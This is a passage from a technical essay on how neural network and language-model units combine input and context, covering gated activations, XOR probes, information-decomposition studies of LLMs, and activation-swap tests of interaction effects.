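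An automatically written description of that neuron refers to the word "is" in connection with state capitals, so the neuron is a promising candidate for conjunctive encoding. Testing this would require measuring its activations for "is" in questions about other subjects and for other words in questions about capitals.

The circuit can't replace this test because the credit-assignment method treats the model as linear around each prompt and, where the model multiplies two quantities, gives each of them half the credit. If one unit computes $SC$, another computes $0.5S + 0.5C$, and both $S$ and $C$ are 1, the method assigns 0.5 to each signal in both units, although only the first unit is conjunctive.

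Multiplication matters because the hidden neurons of Llama 3 and similar models are products of two weighted sums:

$$Y = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u,$$

where SiLU is close to zero for large negative numbers and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Suppose $g$ is 10 for one input and $-10$ for the other, and $u$ is 1 in one context and $-1$ in the other. The activations are 10 and $-10$ for the first input and approximately 0 for the second. The first input therefore has the higher activation in one context and the lower in the other, and half the between-cell variance is interaction. For a rectified unit, such a reversal would have to begin upstream. Here one neuron creates it from two sums that each depend on a single variable.

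An autoencoder feature is usually a weighted sum of a layer's activity with its own threshold, so the analyst should test the sum both before and after the threshold, as with a rectified unit. Larger autoencoders tend to split broad features into narrower ones. A feature for German might become separate features for German articles and German verbs, which changes the number of conjunctive units without any change in the model.

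The number of conjunctive directions would depend on the choice of axes, as the rotated macaque units showed, so hidden neurons remain the most natural units to count. The running vector $h$ has no preferred axes, so we learn little about the model from counting its conjunctive coordinates.

### Reading out arbitrary exclusive-or combinations

Samuel Marks reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) that if a linear classifier could read two features from a language model's activity, it could often read their exclusive-or as well, even when that combination had no obvious use in the model. A purely additive code would not allow this, as the macaque example showed, so the result seemed to suggest far more conjunctive encoding than there was reason to expect.

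The simplest deflationary explanation is that the interactions are a by-product of nonlinear units and are tiny in each one. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units with independent noise and no main effects, and the exclusive-or combination shifts each unit's mean by 0.05 within-cell standard deviations, up in some units and down in others. A readout that adds up all the units with the right signs puts the means of the two cases on opposite sides of its threshold, each 3.2 standard deviations away, so it is correct more than 99.9% of the time. Even if the analyst estimates the weights from only 100 samples per cell, the readout should be about 99% accurate. But with the same samples, an F test corrected for 4,096 units would detect an interaction in only one or two of them.

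The combination may also be an ordinary feature itself. For example, suppose one label records whether a sentence contains "not" and the other records whether the sentence would be true without it. The exclusive-or of the two labels is whether the sentence as written is true, which would be useful for a language model to represent.

The dataset may also be responsible. If the four cells use different wording, a classifier with thousands of weights can learn to recognise the wording. Testing it on sentences with new wording would expose this.

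Even if one of these explanations is correct, a linear readout can still recover the combination of input and context, which is the benefit that Fusi and colleagues attribute to diverse conjunctive units. But successful readout does not show that any one unit is strongly conjunctive, or that the model uses the combination.

### What recent information decompositions measure

Several recent studies apply PID to language models and report synergy, but none uses the input and context labels as sources and a unit's activation as the target.

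| Study | Sources | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Output sizes of two heads | Output sizes of the same two heads one token later |
| Groups of agents | Behaviour of two agents | Behaviour of the same two agents later |
| Vision-language models | Average image representation and average text representation | The model's choice among given answers |

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studies attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer. The researchers had several models write 100-token responses to six kinds of prompt, from correcting grammar to abstract reasoning, and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For one model, they used "experts", larger blocks that the model switches between, instead of heads. They then used an extension of PID that tracks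 information over time to measure the synergy that persists from one token to the next.

Heads in the middle layers had relatively more synergy, and heads in the early and late layers relatively more redundancy. In a model examined at successive checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones. When only half the heads were trained by reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the best results. In supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

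These experiments are good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but weaker evidence that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, and they were compared with random heads from the whole model, so depth could account for part of the difference. Comparing heads within the same layer would control for depth.

The definition of synergy is also a concern. The study's methods section gives $I_{\min}$ as the measure of redundancy, while Riedl and Rosas describe the same analysis as using MMI. Suppose two heads are independent, and the output of each is either large or small and perfectly predicts its own next value. Together they carry 2 bits about their joint future. The usual extension of MMI to this setting assigns 2 bits to persistent synergy, and the remaining terms, some of them negative, cancel out. High synergy between two heads may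 therefore mean only that each head predicts its own future.

Riedl and Rosas also review an experiment with groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the group had to make the sum match a hidden target, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. Pairs of agents showed synergy about their own future behaviour. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. The units here are whole models, so the synergy concerns how agents coordinate rather than how a unit responds to its input.

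Xiu, Luo and Nakayama's *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest to decomposing information by input and context, since one could call the picture the input and the question the context. It analyses 26 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using an approximate version of BROJA suited to high-dimensional data. Synergy made up a large share of the information on two of the sets, which test general visual reasoning and whether models report objects that aren't there. On the other two, one of which covers medical knowledge, synergy was lower and the text had more unique information. The paper also reports that synergy developed mainly when a model was trained to follow instructions about images.

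The target here is the model's answer, and a correct answer can require synergy whatever the individual units do. Suppose each question asks whether a named object is in the picture, and the answer is "yes" half the time for every object and every picture. Then neither the question nor the picture alone gives any information about the correct answer, but together they determine it, so any model that answers correctly has one bit of synergy. Some component must combine the two sources, but the decomposition can't identify which one.

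The estimates also rely on an approximation of how much the text alone reveals about the answer. Xiu and colleagues estimated this by replacing the image with random noise and recording the model's answer. An exact calculation would use the model's average answer over all the images that occur with that text, which may differ from its answer to noise.

For a single unit, the analyst would have to replace the answer with the unit's activation and ask every question about every picture.

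### Swapping input and context

A causal test can start with two prompts that differ in both input and context, such as a request for the capital of the state containing Dallas and a request for the name of the state containing Seattle. The analyst swaps only the city, then only the instruction, then both, and checks whether the separate effects add up to the joint effect. These are invented scores (logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities) for the answer "Austin":

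| | Name the capital | Name the state |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 8 | 1 |
| Seattle | 2 | 1 |

Starting from Dallas and "capital", changing the city lowers the score by 6 and changing the instruction lowers it by 7. If the effects were additive, changing both would lower it by 13, but it falls by only 7. The difference of 6 is the interaction:

$$m(x_1,c_1) - m(x_2,c_1) - m(x_1,c_2) + m(x_2,c_2) = 8 - 2 - 1 + 1 = 6.$$

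The same four prompts give the cell means for every unit in the model. To see whether a particular unit contributes to the interaction in the output:

1. Record the unit's activation in all four prompts, at a matching token position.
2. Calculate its additive prediction for each prompt, as in the analysis of variance.
3. Run the four prompts again with the unit's activation replaced by that prediction, and leave everything else free to respond.
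4. Calculate the interaction in the output again.

If the output's interaction falls from 6 to 4, removing the unit's conjunctive part has removed a third of it. This replacement is more specific than setting the unit to zero because it preserves the unit's main effects.

The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that changing the instruction doesn't also change token positions. The analyst should repeat the test with many cities and wordings, since a single set of four prompts can't separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of its exact words. The interaction also depends on the output scale, so switching from logits to probabilities could create or remove it. Replacing an activation may also produce a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, or other units may compensate for the change. A unit that fails this test may therefore still be conjunctive,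 and may even help the model combine input and context.

### Encoding compared with use

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, tested these two questions separately in the language models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts gave each of two names an attribute and asked about one of them. To test encoding, Shu looked for a direction in the model's activity that indicated whether the two names had the same attribute, which is an exclusive-or combination of the two attributes. Shu found the direction using questions about one name, then tested it on 256 new pairs of names and on questions about the other name. It always ranked the "same" cases above the "different" ones, even when limited to any one of four separate quarters of the activity's coordinates.

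To test use, Shu added the same artificial pattern, representing this relation, to the model's activity under two phrasings of the prompt. The table gives its average effect on the choice between two answer words, in thousandths of a logit:

| Model and answer words | Direct phrasing | Alternative phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, red or blue | 6.54 | −1.76 |
| Qwen, orange or purple | 6.26 | −3.51 |
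| Llama, red or blue | 2.37 | 2.21 |
| Llama, orange or purple | 2.32 | 0.12 |

In Qwen, adding the same activity pattern pushed the answer in opposite directions depending on the phrasing. In Llama, the phrasing made little difference for one pair of answer words but almost eliminated the pattern's effect for the other. The interaction between phrasing and answer words accounts for about 29% of the variation among Llama's four means and less than 1% among Qwen's. But the experiment measures how the output responds to the added pattern, and it crosses phrasing with answer words, so it doesn't test whether any unit encodes an input and a context together.

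The effects are also very small. A change of 0.00654 logits would move a probability of 50% by only 0.16 percentage points. The comparison uses 52 pairs of names, and the phrasings differ in length and question position as well as wording. This single-author preprint therefore gives stronger evidence that the relation is easy to read than for any explanation of why its effect on the answer changes.

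Shu found the same distinction in an image classifier, without changing the prompt. Shu selected two groups of 384 hidden units and separately reduced by 10% each group's response to a change in the picture's background. Weakening the first group's response made the background change matter more to the choice between one pair of bird species and less to the choice between another pair. Weakening the second group's response had the opposite effect. Both choices came from the same run of the network, so the units' activity was identical for both and only the readout differed. Whether a group promotes or opposes an effect can therefore depend on the output, so a causal claim about a conjunctive unit has to specify the output as well as the input and the context.
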